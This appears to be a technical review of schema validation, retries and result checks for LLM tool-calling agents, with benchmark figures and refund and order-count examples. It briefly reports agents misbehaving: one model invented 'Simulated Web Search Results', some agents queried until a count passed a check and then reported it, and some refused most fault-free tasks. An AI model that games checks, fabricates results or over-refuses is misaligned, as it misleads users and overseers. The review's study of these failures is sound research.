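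Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove that if the prompt and the model's earlier reasoning stay the same, a constraint can't make the correct answer less likely, provided that answer satisfies the schema. In their tests on open-weight models, constrained generation matched or beat free generation when both used the same prompt and output format. They attribute most of the harm reported in earlier studies to differences in prompts and formats.

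*The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) reports that constrained generation made a small model's tool calls less accurate. The model, Qwen2.5 1.5B, wrote 200 calls to a calendar tool. When the prompt only asked for JSON, all the calls were valid and 91.5% were correct. With constrained generation, all were still valid but only 48.0% were correct. Nearly all the errors were wrong durations, such as 180 minutes for a 30-minute meeting.

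The removal of invalid text can't easily explain this loss, because the model hadn't been writing any. The prompt may have differed, or the constraint may have been stricter than the schema, for example by forcing a particular order of fields. A developer who tracked only validity would have missed the loss. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), Llama and Mistral models also wrote only valid calls without the constraint, and adding it changed their accuracy by 0.0 percentage points.

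Constraints can also affect whether a model calls a tool at all. Lee (2026), in *Repair, Not Improvement*, restricted the output of three small Qwen models to one of ten tool names or "None". In English, the smallest model chose the right tool 43% of the time, up from 17% when it could write any one-line answer. But when no tool was suitable, it correctly declined 36% of the time, down from 59%. The effect on declining varied between models and languages.

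Li, Zhang and Lv (2026), in *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs*, found that several models stopped calling tools when their final answer had to follow a JSON schema. One model instead filled in a company's background with "Simulated Web Search Results". The software applied the schema to everything the models wrote. Some models begin a tool call with an angle bracket, which the schema didn't allow there, so they couldn't make the call. The researchers fixed the problem by applying the schema only after the model had finished its tool calls.

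### A rejected refund call

With validation and a retry, the model can write anything, but code checks the text before another component uses it. Suppose the refund tool takes a whole number of cents:

1. The model writes `{"order_id": "A-1001", "amount": "$49.99"}`.
2. The validator finds text in a field that must hold an integer. The harness doesn't run the tool, and returns this error to the model:

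```json
{
  "field": "amount",
  "received": "$49.99",
  "expected": "an integer number of US cents"
}
```

3. The model writes `{"order_id": "A-1001", "amount": 4999}`.
4. The validator accepts the call, and the harness runs it.

The retry can't cause a double refund because the first call never reached the tool. The harness should also limit the number of attempts so that a model repeating the same mistake doesn't run forever.

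The wording of the error message can affect how the model corrects the value. If the message specified only an integer, the model might drop the decimals and write 49. The validator would accept that, and the customer would get 49 cents.

### What to put in the error message

*Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (Ray and Goyal, 2026) tested error messages on 50 short text games. In each game, a model had four attempts to write a winning plan of up to four commands.

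| Content of the error message | Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---:|---:|
| The original rejection message | 28% | 16% |
| The position and the rejected command | 36% | 18% |
| The same plus a list of valid commands, as JSON | 72% | 58% |
| The same plus a list of valid commands, as prose | 70% | 58% |

Most of the improvement came from the list of valid commands, and whether the message was JSON or prose made little difference. Similarly, in *SilentProbe*, models stopped guessing department names once the schema listed them. However, a validator can't offer such a list for every field. For a refund, it would need the correct amount, which it could then fill in without the model.

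Stronger models need less help with mistakes in their own tool calls. Xu and Wu (2026) tested five OpenAI models, from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra, in *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most*. When a call lacked a required field or had a value in the wrong format, the models recovered 79% to 88% of the time, and the error message "Operation failed." worked about as well as a detailed one.

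But advice that an agent can't follow does harm. When a login had expired, the models recovered 82% of the time if the message gave only the cause, and 45% of the time if it also told them to run a terminal command, which they had no way to do. GPT-6 Astra's recovery rate fell from 75% to 6%, although it had a login tool that would have solved the problem.

The harness, rather than the model, should probably retry calls that fail with a temporary error. In *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026), five of six open-weight models repeated the call after such an error in at most 37% of cases.

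### Errors that hide other errors

*Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (Verma, 2026) studied retries on nine OpenAI and Anthropic models. In each run, the model identified entities, gathered facts and then answered a question. Pydantic, a Python validation library, checked the output of each of these three steps, and the model could retry each one up to three times.

The models produced correctly formatted output on 76% of first attempts, and 948 of 973 runs eventually completed all three steps. So retries repaired most of the invalid outputs, though Verma didn't check whether the values in them were correct.

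Of the 25 incomplete runs, 24 came from Claude Haiku 4.5. All 475 of its first attempts failed because it wrapped its JSON in Markdown code fences. The validator reported a parsing error, and the model usually removed the fences within one or two retries. In those 24 runs, however, the text in one field was also too long, which the parsing error didn't show. In 23 of them, the model received the length error only once before it ran out of attempts.

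Verma suggests removing the marks before validation, so that the first error message shows the real problem, but didn't test this. With retries, Haiku needed 9.4 attempts per completed run, compared with three for a run without errors.

Some rejections arguably happened because the schema was too strict. Claude Sonnet 4.6 exceeded a length limit 18 times, mostly by a small margin. When Verma checked the same outputs against looser limits, all 18 passed. If the next component can handle slightly longer text, raising the limit takes less compute than retrying.

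### A trial in which nothing succeeded

Sigdel and Baral (2026), in *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents*, tried to separate the effect of a schema from the effect of the information in it. They wrote one set of rules for each tool and presented it in three ways:

- **Prose:** ordinary documentation.
- **Schema:** the same rules in JSON Schema.
- **Schema with diagnostics:** the same schema, plus a structured error for each faulty field when a call is invalid.

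The agent had to diagnose software problems from logs, settings and code, with a limit of 3, 5, 8 or 12 steps. The researchers ran one very small model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, on eight tasks with three random seeds. These are the averages over 276 runs:

| | Prose | Schema | Schema with diagnostics |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Invalid calls | 5.39 | 3.72 | 3.72 |
| Valid calls that failed when run | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
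| Valid calls that didn't help with the task | 0.93 | 3.03 | 3.03 |
| Tasks solved | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Schemas reduced invalid calls by about a third, but unhelpful calls ("semantic misuse") more than tripled. The model's choices may have been equally poor with and without schemas. Only a valid call can count as semantic misuse, so schemas may just have let more of the poor choices reach the tools. The three kinds of bad call add up to almost the same total in every column (6.86 and 6.75), which is consistent with this explanation.

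The diagnostics did not change the averages, possibly because a model with half a billion parameters is too weak to use them. Detailed errors greatly helped Ray and Goyal's models, which were at least 16 times larger, and the 9-billion-parameter model that Chattopadhyay and colleagues tested with SchemaShield-Lite.

The trial had no successes, so it can't show whether schemas help agents finish tasks. If the model can't do the tasks to begin with, a method that would otherwise double the success rate gives the same result as a useless one. The trial also can't measure recovery, which the researchers define as the chance of success after an invalid call.

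It also does not show that the true success rate is zero. If $n$ independent runs all fail, the true rate could still be as high as $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$ at the 95% confidence level. This limit is about 3% for the roughly 90 runs in each condition. But the runs repeat the same eight tasks, and counting each task only once raises the limit to 31%. Sigdel and Baral call the study a pilot and limit their claims accordingly. A useful follow-up would need a model that solves some of the tasks but not all.

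### Six implementations of the same workflows

*Schema-Validated LLM Workflows* (Shapiro, Al-Khatib and colleagues, 2026), a larger comparison, distinguishes between output in a valid form and output with correct values. It tested GPT-4o mini on five kinds of office work: extracting data from invoices and complaints, writing database queries, summarising reports, answering questions about policies, and routing support requests. It compared implementations in five Python frameworks and a plain SDK, all using the same schemas. Each implementation ran 300 distinct tasks three times, for 5,400 runs in total.

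A smaller test with 25 tasks per implementation measured the effect of retries. The last two columns come from that test.

| Implementation | Valid outputs | Average quality (0 to 1) | Valid in small test, with or without retries | Model calls per task with retries |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| LangGraph | 100.0% | 0.940 | 100% | 1.0 |
| PydanticAI | 100.0% | 0.935 | 100% | 1.0 |
| DSPy | 99.8% | 0.911 | 80% | 1.6 |
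| Plain SDK | 38.8% | 0.367 | 100% | 1.0 |
| Agno | 38.8% | 0.365 | 80% | 1.6 |
| CrewAI | 32.8% | 0.308 | 60% | 2.2 |

Of the 3,691 valid outputs, 35% still scored below 0.99 for quality. The share was 54% for data extraction and 61% for policy questions. The scores are automatic, and nobody has yet checked by hand how many of these outputs contain real errors.

The six implementations differ mainly in how often they return valid output. If invalid outputs scored about zero, the average quality of the valid ones (the overall average divided by the share that were valid) was between 0.91 and 0.95 for all six. So the values in the plain SDK's valid outputs were about as good as those in PydanticAI's.

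The low validity rates are suspicious, though. Each task was run three times, and on three of the five kinds of work, exactly 33.3% of the plain SDK's outputs were valid. Perhaps two of the three rounds failed for a technical reason, such as a usage limit. In the small test, all of the plain SDK's outputs were valid, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. This table is therefore a poor basis for choosing a framework.

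In the small test, retries increased the number of model calls by 60% for DSPy and Agno and by 120% for CrewAI, but produced no additional valid outputs. The averages are what we would expect if every failing task used four calls and still failed. In Verma's study, by contrast, retries fixed most failures because the model could correct its own formatting. Retries don't fix faults in the code that connects the framework to the model.

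Shapiro and colleagues also added task-specific checks to PydanticAI, such as one that rejects database queries that could change data. Average quality rose from 0.966 to 0.973 for policy questions and from 0.920 to 0.933 for support requests, but didn't change for database queries.

### AgentFixer's fifteen checks

IBM's AgentFixer goes beyond schema checks and looks for problems in the records of an agent's model calls, including in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model).

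| What AgentFixer examines | Checks | Method |
|---|---|---|
| The input, against the system prompt | Schema; instructions; format | Language model |
| The system prompt itself | Contradictions; examples that don't fit the task; missing edge cases; gaps in the examples | Language model |
| The output, against the system prompt | Schema; instructions; format | Language model |
| The text of the output | Unusual characters; excessive repetition; Python syntax errors | Code |
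| The output, against the input | Missing, changed or invented information | Code |
| The reasoning, against the action | Actions that don't match the stated reasoning | Language model |

Mulian and colleagues at IBM applied the checks to CUGA, IBM's agent, as it attempted 24 tasks from the AppWorld benchmark with three models. The checks detected issues at rates of 64% to 88%, but many caused no failure because the models corrected or tolerated them. At such rates, an agent that stopped at every alert would rarely finish a task.

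The researchers used the findings to rewrite CUGA's prompts, for instance by correcting examples that contradicted the instructions and making variable names consistent. They then tested the new prompts on 204 tasks from another benchmark, WebArena. The share of tasks that CUGA solved in at least one of three attempts rose from 47% to 52% with GPT-4o, from 38% to 46% with Llama 4 Maverick, and from 35% to 42% with Mistral Medium. Average success rates rose by three or four percentage points.

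These gains come from better prompts, not from blocking bad outputs at runtime. The study also didn't include a comparison with prompts that developers improved without AgentFixer, so any careful revision might have produced some of the gain.

### Checks in IBM's Agent Lifecycle Toolkit

IBM's Agent Lifecycle Toolkit does run checks while the agent works. Wright, Tsay and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Lifecycle Toolkit (ALTK)*, describe ten components that developers can add to an existing agent separately. One of them, SPARC, examines each tool call before it runs, in three ways:

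- **Syntax:** Code looks for tools that don't exist, missing or unknown arguments, wrong types and other schema violations.
- **Meaning:** One or more language models judge whether the tool suits the request, whether the values come from the conversation, and whether the agent has skipped a necessary earlier step.
- **Units and formats:** SPARC looks for mismatches, for instance in dates or currencies, and converts values to what the tool's definition asks for.

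If SPARC rejects a call, the agent receives the reason and a suggested correction. In the refund example, SPARC could catch an amount in the wrong unit if the tool's definition states the unit. It might also catch a total taken from another order.

The measured gains are small. On airline customer-service tasks from the τ-bench benchmark, GPT-4o's single-attempt success rate rose from 47.0% to 48.5%, and the share of tasks it solved in all four attempts rose from 26% to 30%. The airline set has only 50 tasks, so the second gain amounts to two tasks. The toolkit's developers ran this evaluation and didn't separate the effects of the three kinds of check, so the syntax check, which takes little compute, may have contributed most of the gain or none of it.

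Two other components process or check what tools return. The JSON Processor has the model write a program to read long results. Kate and colleagues tested this method and found that it improved accuracy by 16% on average across their models. Silent Error Review has a language model check whether a result answers the user's request, to catch responses such as "Service under maintenance" that are marked as successful. In the developers' test on database questions, this review nearly doubled one measure of how many questions the agent fully or partly answered, and the agent needed fewer steps.

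## Trials of checks on what tools return

A tool can return a wrong result even when the call is correct. To detect this, a validator needs something to compare the result with. Panthi and Abdelfattah's system compares it with the tool's earlier results and warns the agent if it looks suspicious. Dip and colleagues' system sends the tool further queries whose answers should agree with the result, and it can withhold a suspicious value from the agent.

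### Rules learned from clean results

Panthi and Abdelfattah's system, Outcome Monitors, learns its rules from runs in which nothing went wrong. An ordinary program reads each tool's calls and results and keeps the patterns that held every time. These are its main kinds of rule, each with a result from the shop's order lookup that would break it:

| Rule | When the program accepts it | Result that breaks it |
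|---|---|---|
| Required field | Every clean result has the field | There is no `total` |
| Type | The clean results show which types occur | `total` is the text `"49.99"` |
| Echoed argument | The field equals the call's argument in at least two results | The call asks for A-1001 and the result has A-1010 |
| Positive value | The number is above zero in at least three results | `total` is -4999 |
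| Known category | At least four results contain no more than eight different words | `currency` is `xyz` |
| Linear relation | One straight-line formula links two numbers in at least four results | `total` isn't `subtotal` plus a delivery fee of 500 cents |

Building the rules takes very little computing. For the ToolMaze benchmark, the program built five overlapping sets of rules from 400 fault-free tasks in under two seconds, without calling a model. It used several sets so that it could check each task against rules built only from other tasks.

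Some rules are based on very few examples, so they may be coincidences. If the shop happened to charge the same delivery fee on the four recorded orders, the first order with free delivery would break the last rule in the table. A wrong result can also satisfy every rule, as the faulty cache's total of 2950 for order A-1001 would.

When a result breaks a rule, the agent still receives the whole result, but with a notice attached. In the shop it might look like this:

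```json
{
  "tool_result": { "order_id": "A-1001", "total": -4999, "currency": "usd" },
  "outcome_contract": {
    "status": "inconsistent",
    "violation": {
      "tool": "get_order",
      "property": "nonpositive_value",
      "path": "total",
      "observed": -4999
    },
    "admissible_recovery_tools": ["get_order", "get_payment"]
  }
}
```

The last field lists tools that might supply the right value, including the original one. The notice is not binding, so the agent can repeat the call, switch to another tool or use the suspicious total anyway.

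### More completed tasks

Panthi and Abdelfattah tested the notices on 80 ToolMaze tasks from the two hardest levels, where an agent can route around a broken tool. Every task had a silent fault. They also tested the notices on 50 retail tasks from τ-bench, with two faults in the order lookup. One gave the order an impossible status, and the other caused a mismatch between the payment and the item prices.

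| Test | Completed without notices | Completed with notices |
|---|---:|---:|
| ToolMaze, two DeepSeek and two Qwen models | 35 of 320 (10.9%) | 90 of 320 (28.1%) |
| ToolMaze, MiniMax M3 | 5 of 80 (6.3%) | 20 of 80 (25.0%) |
| τ-bench, impossible status, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 6 of 50 (12.0%) | 20 of 50 (40.0%) |
| τ-bench, inconsistent payment, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 35 of 50 (70.0%) | 35 of 50 (70.0%) |

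All five models improved on ToolMaze, but most runs failed even with the notices. In the four-model test, agents switched to a listed substitute after about half of the notices and repeated the original call after 14% of them.

On τ-bench, the notices helped only with the impossible status, which stopped agents from finishing. Most agents completed their tasks despite the inconsistent payment, so the notices had less room to help. DeepSeek V4 Pro showed a similar pattern, gaining 18 percentage points with the impossible status and 6 with the inconsistent payment. The researchers chose two faults that the rules could detect, so these results show whether a notice is useful, not how often the system would find a fault.

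On another 80 ToolMaze tasks, a second model that reviewed each call before it ran raised completion by about 4 points, compared with 15 for the notices. It also increased the cost of the runs by 498%, compared with 7% for the notices.

### The list of tools made the difference

To find out which part of the notice helped, Panthi and Abdelfattah attached a general caution to every tool result, with or without the list of recovery tools. Two DeepSeek models each attempted 57 tasks per condition.

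| | DeepSeek V4 Flash | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No caution | 17 | 12 | 29 of 114 |
| Caution without the list | 14 | 16 | 30 of 114 |
| Caution with the list | 19 | 24 | 43 of 114 |

The caution made almost no difference without the list. Most of the gain with the list came from DeepSeek V4 Pro. In another test, naming the exact field that broke a rule worked no better than a general caution with the same list (40 tasks completed against 43). However, a test this size could easily miss a difference of 10 points.

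This finding is also a limitation. ToolMaze's published data records which tools can replace each other, so a program could write the lists. In the shop, a developer would have to write them, and some tools have no substitute.

*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) also found that more detail about an error didn't help. Code checked whether an agent's stated total matched its tool results and whether the agent had made every required call. When a check failed, the harness returned the agent to the last step at which it had gathered facts. The agent recovered in 16% of cases when it simply tried again, 45% when the harness named the failed check, and 36% when the harness also gave the values involved, which often included the correct total.

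However, those were mostly the agent's own mistakes, and the tools still worked. Dubey's harness doesn't attempt this repair after a malformed tool result, because a broken tool would probably return the same thing again.

### False alarms and missed faults

On ToolMaze, Panthi and Abdelfattah's rules flagged 80% of silent faults and 1.4% of correct results. If false alarms are independent, a run with ten correct results has a $1 - 0.986^{10} \approx 13\%$ chance of at least one. This is close to the observed rate, as 14 of 114 fault-free runs (12%) had false notices. Agents completed 74 of the 114 tasks with the system and 74 without it. Five tasks succeeded only with it and five only without it.

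The researchers also ran the rules without an agent, on recorded responses from 427 public tools, and the rules flagged 0.8% of the responses. Some of these alarms were correct. For example, a flight tool had returned an error message about an invalid airport code in a response marked as successful. Nobody checked every flagged response, so 0.8% is neither a fault rate nor a false alarm rate.

In all but the last of these tests, the faults may have been ones the rules were well suited to catch. For a harder test, someone who hadn't seen the rules wrote eight faults based on the incidents in Wu's history. The system detected them in 46% of cases with DeepSeek V4 Flash and 45% with V4 Pro. With Flash, it caught 25 of 30 faults that affected structured values, such as values shifted into the wrong fields, but only 6 of 27 that corrupted content within plausible text. It missed all eight truncated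 results.

In this test, the completion rate was about two thirds with or without the notices. But completed runs could still contain errors. Among the 122 unguarded runs where the researchers could trace the false value, it reached a later call or the final answer in 27, and 17 of those 27 still passed.

Dubey tested a simpler check, which flags a result if it has none of the shapes its tool can return. It flagged 46% of runs with corrupted content and none of 1,825 fault-free runs. This check can't detect a wrong number either if the result still has the right shape. Dubey concludes that detecting such an error requires an outside reference.

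### Counting the records that don't match

Dip and colleagues' system, SilentGuard, obtains such a reference by sending more queries to the same tool. They built it for failures like those in their survey of research databases, where an API ignores a filter and returns a count that is far too high.

Suppose the shop has 120 orders, of which 45 have shipped. When an agent asks how many have shipped, the harness also queries how many have not shipped and how many orders there are in total. The shipped and unshipped counts should add up to the total.

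| Query | Filter works | Filter ignored |
|---|---:|---:|
| Orders that have shipped | 45 | 120 |
| Orders that have not shipped | 75 | 120 |
| Sum of these two counts | 120 | 240 |
| All orders | 120 | 120 |

If the API ignores the filter in both queries, the sum is 240 instead of 120. If it ignores the filter in the agent's query but handles "not shipped" correctly, the sum is 195, which is also wrong. The harness can detect either error without having the right answer.

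For a query with several conditions, the harness tests each condition $C$ separately. If $R$ stands for the remaining conditions and $N$ for the count that the API returns, the rule is

$$N(R \text{ and } C) + N(R \text{ and not } C) = N(R).$$

A rule like this, which holds for every correct answer, is called an invariant. Here is what SilentGuard does when the API ignores the filter:

1. The agent asks for shipped orders, and the API returns 120.
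2. The harness sends the extra queries and finds that the counts don't add up.
3. It sends the agent's query again and repeats the check, in case the fault was temporary.
4. If the check fails again, the harness removes the count from the result and tells the agent that it couldn't verify the number.
5. If the agent still answers with an unverified count, the harness rejects the answer. After two rejections, it answers that the count cannot be determined.

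SilentGuard has similar checks for other requests. When a tool returns a list, the harness can check that every record matches the requested filter. If an API publishes its parameters, the harness can reject any request that uses an unlisted parameter.

SilentGuard also uses learned rules like those in Outcome Monitors, but it normally only warns when a result breaks one. It estimates a rule's false alarm rate as $1/(n+2)$, where $n$ is the number of clean results in which the rule held. It withholds a value only if the estimate is at most 1%, which requires at least 98 such results. ToolGate also withholds rejected results from the agent, but its conditions are handwritten and need no extra queries.

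### Warning the agent or withholding the value

Dip and colleagues built a benchmark, AgentOrchBench, in which agents count how many of the 400 made-up records in a catalogue meet two or three conditions. The catalogue returns only a count, so agents can't inspect the records. In some runs, the catalogue has one of six silent faults, such as ignoring a filter or treating "and" as "or", and the fault persists however often the agent queries the catalogue.

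Seven open-weight models attempted the tasks. These are the average results when the harness did nothing, warned the agent about a failed count check, warned it and also allowed it to answer "cannot be determined", or withheld the value:

| | Wrong | Correct | No count given | Correct when there was no fault |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No guard | 74.0% | 16.4% | 9.6% | 84.9% |
| Warning | 70.1% | 14.1% | 15.9% | 86.3% |
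| Warning, and the agent may abstain | 18.2% | 5.0% | 76.8% | 83.5% |
| SilentGuard withholds the value | 1.7% | 2.4% | 95.8% | 84.9% |

The warning alone had little effect, although agents noticed it. In a related test, their stated confidence fell from 1.00 on clean runs to 0.43 after a warning, and 40% of their wrong answers mentioned the warning. The agents seem to have assumed they had to give a number.

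Allowing agents to abstain therefore helped a great deal, but between 0% and 59% of answers were still wrong, depending on the model. Permission to abstain did not help without a check. When a prompt only cautioned agents about their tools and allowed them to abstain, 73.3% of answers were wrong.

One comparison used another model as the judge to rate each result. The harness either passed the rating on as advice or withheld any result rated suspect, which separates the effect of the extra queries from the effect of withholding.

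| What the judge saw | Wrong answers, advice only | Wrong answers, suspect results withheld |
|---|---:|---:|
| The request and the result | 71.7% | 70.8% |
| These and the extra queries' results | 71.2% | 6.1% |

Neither measure worked alone. A judge could not detect that a plausible count was wrong when it saw only the count, and agents usually did not follow good advice.

Hiding the suspicious count also mattered. When the harness accepted only verified counts but left the failed count visible, 8.8% of answers were wrong. For about half of those wrong answers, the agent had kept asking different questions until a count passed the check, then reported that count.

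The 1.7% applies to faults that the count check was designed to detect, so it is a best case, like the perfect score of Gupta's contract gate. The researchers were unusually careful, though. They froze the code and wrote down 39 predictions before the planned runs, and they report the 13 that failed.

### Three frontier models

The researchers then ran the same tasks on three models from OpenAI that were more capable than most of the open-weight ones. These are the shares of wrong answers under silent faults:

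| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No guard | 89.4% | 62.3% | 59.0% |
| Warning | 11.3% | 53.9% | 63.2% |
| Warning, and the agent may abstain | 2.3% | 35.9% | 45.1% |
| SilentGuard withholds the value | 0.0% | 0.2% | 1.4% |

Sol accepted the faulty counts most often but responded well to a warning. Terra and Luna often gave the wrong number even when they were allowed to abstain. A developer who tested warnings only on Sol would greatly overestimate how well warnings work.

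When there was no fault, warnings also seemed to reduce average accuracy from 92.1% to 71.8%, while SilentGuard raised it to 98.1%. The drop is hard to explain, because a correct count should pass the check and trigger no warning. The researchers did these runs on an internal platform at Genentech, a biotechnology company that all three list as an affiliation, and company policy prevents them from releasing the logs.

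Telling the three models to run the count check themselves reduced wrong answers to 4.5%. But they then answered only 20.4% of fault-free tasks correctly, apparently because they refused most of the others. Running the same check in the harness did not cause this loss of correct answers.

### Nine real APIs

For a more realistic test, Dip and colleagues gave agents documentation for nine public research APIs with the name of one filter slightly wrong. All nine APIs silently ignore the wrong name.

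| Seven open-weight models | Wrong | Correct |
|---|---:|---:|
| No guard | 89.8% | 3.5% |
| Parameter check alone | 21.0% | 70.8% |
| SilentGuard | 21.3% | 69.5% |

The three GPT-5.6 models also improved, with wrong answers falling from 57.8% to 8.9%.

The count check added no improvement here, since the parameter check alone did as well as both together. In the parameter check, the harness compares each request with the API's published list of parameters and rejects unknown names before the call runs. The agent then usually finds the right name. Most answers became correct instead of missing because the agent learns from the rejection what it can fix, which it doesn't learn when a count is withheld.

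The parameter check works less well when a filter is part of a longer search query. This is the case in NCBI's gene database, where 57% of answers were still wrong with SilentGuard. The check also misses bad values in valid parameters. In a separate test, the documentation for iNaturalist gave dates in a format that the site ignores. Agents were wrong 97.1% of the time without a guard and every time with the parameter check alone.

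SilentGuard has another check for this case, which changes the filter's value and resends the query. An unchanged count suggests that the API ignored the filter. This check reduced the rate of wrong answers to 20.0%, but the rate of correct answers was only 2.9%. The harness could detect that the date had no effect, but could not determine which format the site required.

### Why warnings helped on ToolMaze but not with counts

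Panthi and Abdelfattah's warnings more than doubled completion on ToolMaze, while the warnings in Dip and colleagues' main test barely reduced wrong answers. Dip and colleagues also tested Outcome Monitors on both ToolMaze and the count tasks, so differences between the research groups can't explain the gap. On ToolMaze, adding the Outcome Monitors notices to a prompt with a checklist raised success under silent faults from 23.2% to 32.7%. On the count tasks, the notices reduced wrong answers only from 74.0% to 72.2%.

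Differences between the faults explain part of this, because a negative price breaks a learned rule but a wrong count that looks plausible rarely does. The learned rules flagged only 3.5% of the runs with faulty counts, a lower rate than the 6.2% of clean runs they flagged by mistake. But this can't be the whole explanation, because SilentGuard's count check detected most of the count faults and its warning was still ineffective.

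The agents also had different ways to recover. Panthi and Abdelfattah chose ToolMaze tasks with alternative routes, and their notices listed the tools. In Dip and colleagues' count tasks, asking again returned the same wrong number. Listing recovery tools in the warning helped here too, reducing wrong answers from 70.1% to 37.2%. But most of the other answers gave no count, and only 9.8% were correct. A program that recounted the records by other routes got 57.3% right, so better answers were often available.

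The two trials measure different outcomes. Panthi and Abdelfattah count completed tasks, so an agent that stops and admits failure scores no better than one that invents an answer. Dip and colleagues count wrong answers separately from missing ones. SilentGuard would look harmful if judged only by completed tasks, because correct answers under faults fell from 16.4% to 2.4% in the main count test. The ToolMaze completion rates don't show whether the notices made agents more likely to admit the remaining failures.

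How much an agent gains by rejecting a bad result also depends on what the agent can do without that result. In *Don't Blindly Trust It*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) had agents search for answers to questions and gave them correct pages, misleading pages or no evidence. They scored each answer from 0 to 100 by how well its words matched the correct answer.

| What the search returned | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4o |
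|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Correct pages | 44.8 | 39.1 | 65.8 |
| No evidence | 22.3 | 2.9 | 52.7 |
| Misleading pages | 4.7 | 0.1 | 2.8 |

A harness that withheld the misleading pages would raise GPT-4o's score by about 50 points, because the model can answer many of the questions from memory, but it would raise Llama's by fewer than three. Qwen scored 39.1 when only the early results were misleading and later searches worked, so an agent that can get a good result later may not need much protection from misleading ones.

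This probably also explains why instructions to verify results worked better for Yang and colleagues. Their agents could often compare a search result or a calculation with what they already knew, whereas no model could know how many records in a made-up catalogue meet three conditions. In Yang and colleagues' tests, even labelling a search result as unreliable made every model adopt fewer wrong answers.

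A developer's choice therefore depends mostly on whether the agent has another way to get the value. If it does, a notice that lists the alternatives can help it finish; otherwise, the harness should withhold the value. SilentGuard can withhold a result and name other tools at the same time.

### Unanswered tasks

Any system that withholds enough answers will reduce the number of wrong ones. Gurram therefore compared a monitor with one that withheld the same number of answers at random, and the random one did better. SilentGuard passes this kind of test. Dip and colleagues combined their clean and faulty results to estimate what would happen if a quarter of runs had a fault:

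| | Tasks answered | Wrong answers, as a share of those given |
|---|---:|---:|
| No guard | 90% | 24.6% |
| SilentGuard | 67% | 3.3% |

Withholding answers at random would leave the second figure at about 24.6%.

Whether this is worth the unanswered tasks depends on how much a wrong answer costs. Suppose that a correct answer is worth 1 point, a missing answer 0, and a wrong answer $-\lambda$. In the faulty runs of the main test, SilentGuard loses 14.0 percentage points of correct answers and avoids 72.3 points of wrong ones, so it does better than no guard if

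$$\lambda > \frac{14.0}{72.3} \approx 0.2.$$

When agents count matching records, SilentGuard is worth using if a wrong answer does more than a fifth as much harm as a correct answer does good. The trade-off is worse when agents have to list the records. On faults that the researchers wrote after finishing the method, SilentGuard reduced wrong lists from 37.8% to 11.5%, but it also reduced correct lists from 56.7% to 7.1%. A wrong list would have to do more than 1.9 times as much harm as a correct list does good ($\lambda > 1.9$) for SilentGuard to be worth using.

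Some of the withheld values are correct. One of the six faults makes the catalogue ignore "not". The agent's count is then usually right, but the check fails because the harness's query for the records that don't match returns a wrong number.

The program that recounts by other routes gave wrong answers only 3.0% of the time on the six original faults. But on six new types of fault, tested without a model, 49 of its 216 answers were wrong counts that it had marked as verified. That mark would give a user more reason to believe them than an ordinary wrong answer.

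### Extra queries and repeated calls

The count check needs two extra queries for each condition, or about five per filtered count in the benchmark. With SilentGuard, a faulty run took 18.9 seconds on average, compared with 9.2 seconds without a guard, and used nearly three times as many tokens. Stopping at the first failed condition would catch the same faults and reduce the extra queries on faulty results from 5.2 to 2.3. It would not reduce the extra queries on correct results, which are presumably far more common in normal use. The check could be expensive with an API that charges for each call.

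Sending every call twice and keeping the second result is simpler than SilentGuard and works better when a fault clears quickly. On ToolMaze faults that affected only the first call, it raised success to 60.4%, compared with 47.6% for SilentGuard. It had almost no effect on lasting faults in the count tasks. It also repeated an average of 2.36 bookings, payments or messages per run, so a shop that used it with a refund tool could pay customers twice.

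### Wrong counts that add up

An API can return a wrong count without breaking the invariant. Suppose 45 of the shop's 120 orders went out in a delivery batch called `batch_1` and another 15 in `batch_10`. If the API matches only the beginning of a name, a search for `batch_1` returns 60 orders, and a search for all the others returns the remaining 60. The counts add up to 120, so the check passes and the agent reports 60 instead of 45.

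The check couldn't detect some of Dip and colleagues' six new types of fault. Without a guard, 61.1% of the answers were wrong, and with SilentGuard, 24.5% still were. Every remaining wrong answer came from a run in which the check had passed. When an API answered all the queries consistently but falsely, the check caught only 2.8% of such answers. Only an independent source, such as the shop's own payment records, could reveal the rest.

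The check can also miss an error because the agent sent the wrong query. The researchers replayed the final queries behind 60 wrong answers from the test on real APIs, and the count check would have caught only 8. In 38 of the others, the agent had written a different query from the one it needed, for example by searching for plain words instead of using a filter, and the API's counts for that query added up.

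Correct counts can also fail the check. If 45 orders have shipped, 70 have not, and 5 have no recorded status, a database may leave those 5 out of both filtered counts. The sum is then 115 instead of 120, and the harness withholds a correct answer. The same can happen if a customer places an order between two of the queries. The rule held for all 25 live queries that the researchers tried, but a developer should test it on each tool before using it to block answers.
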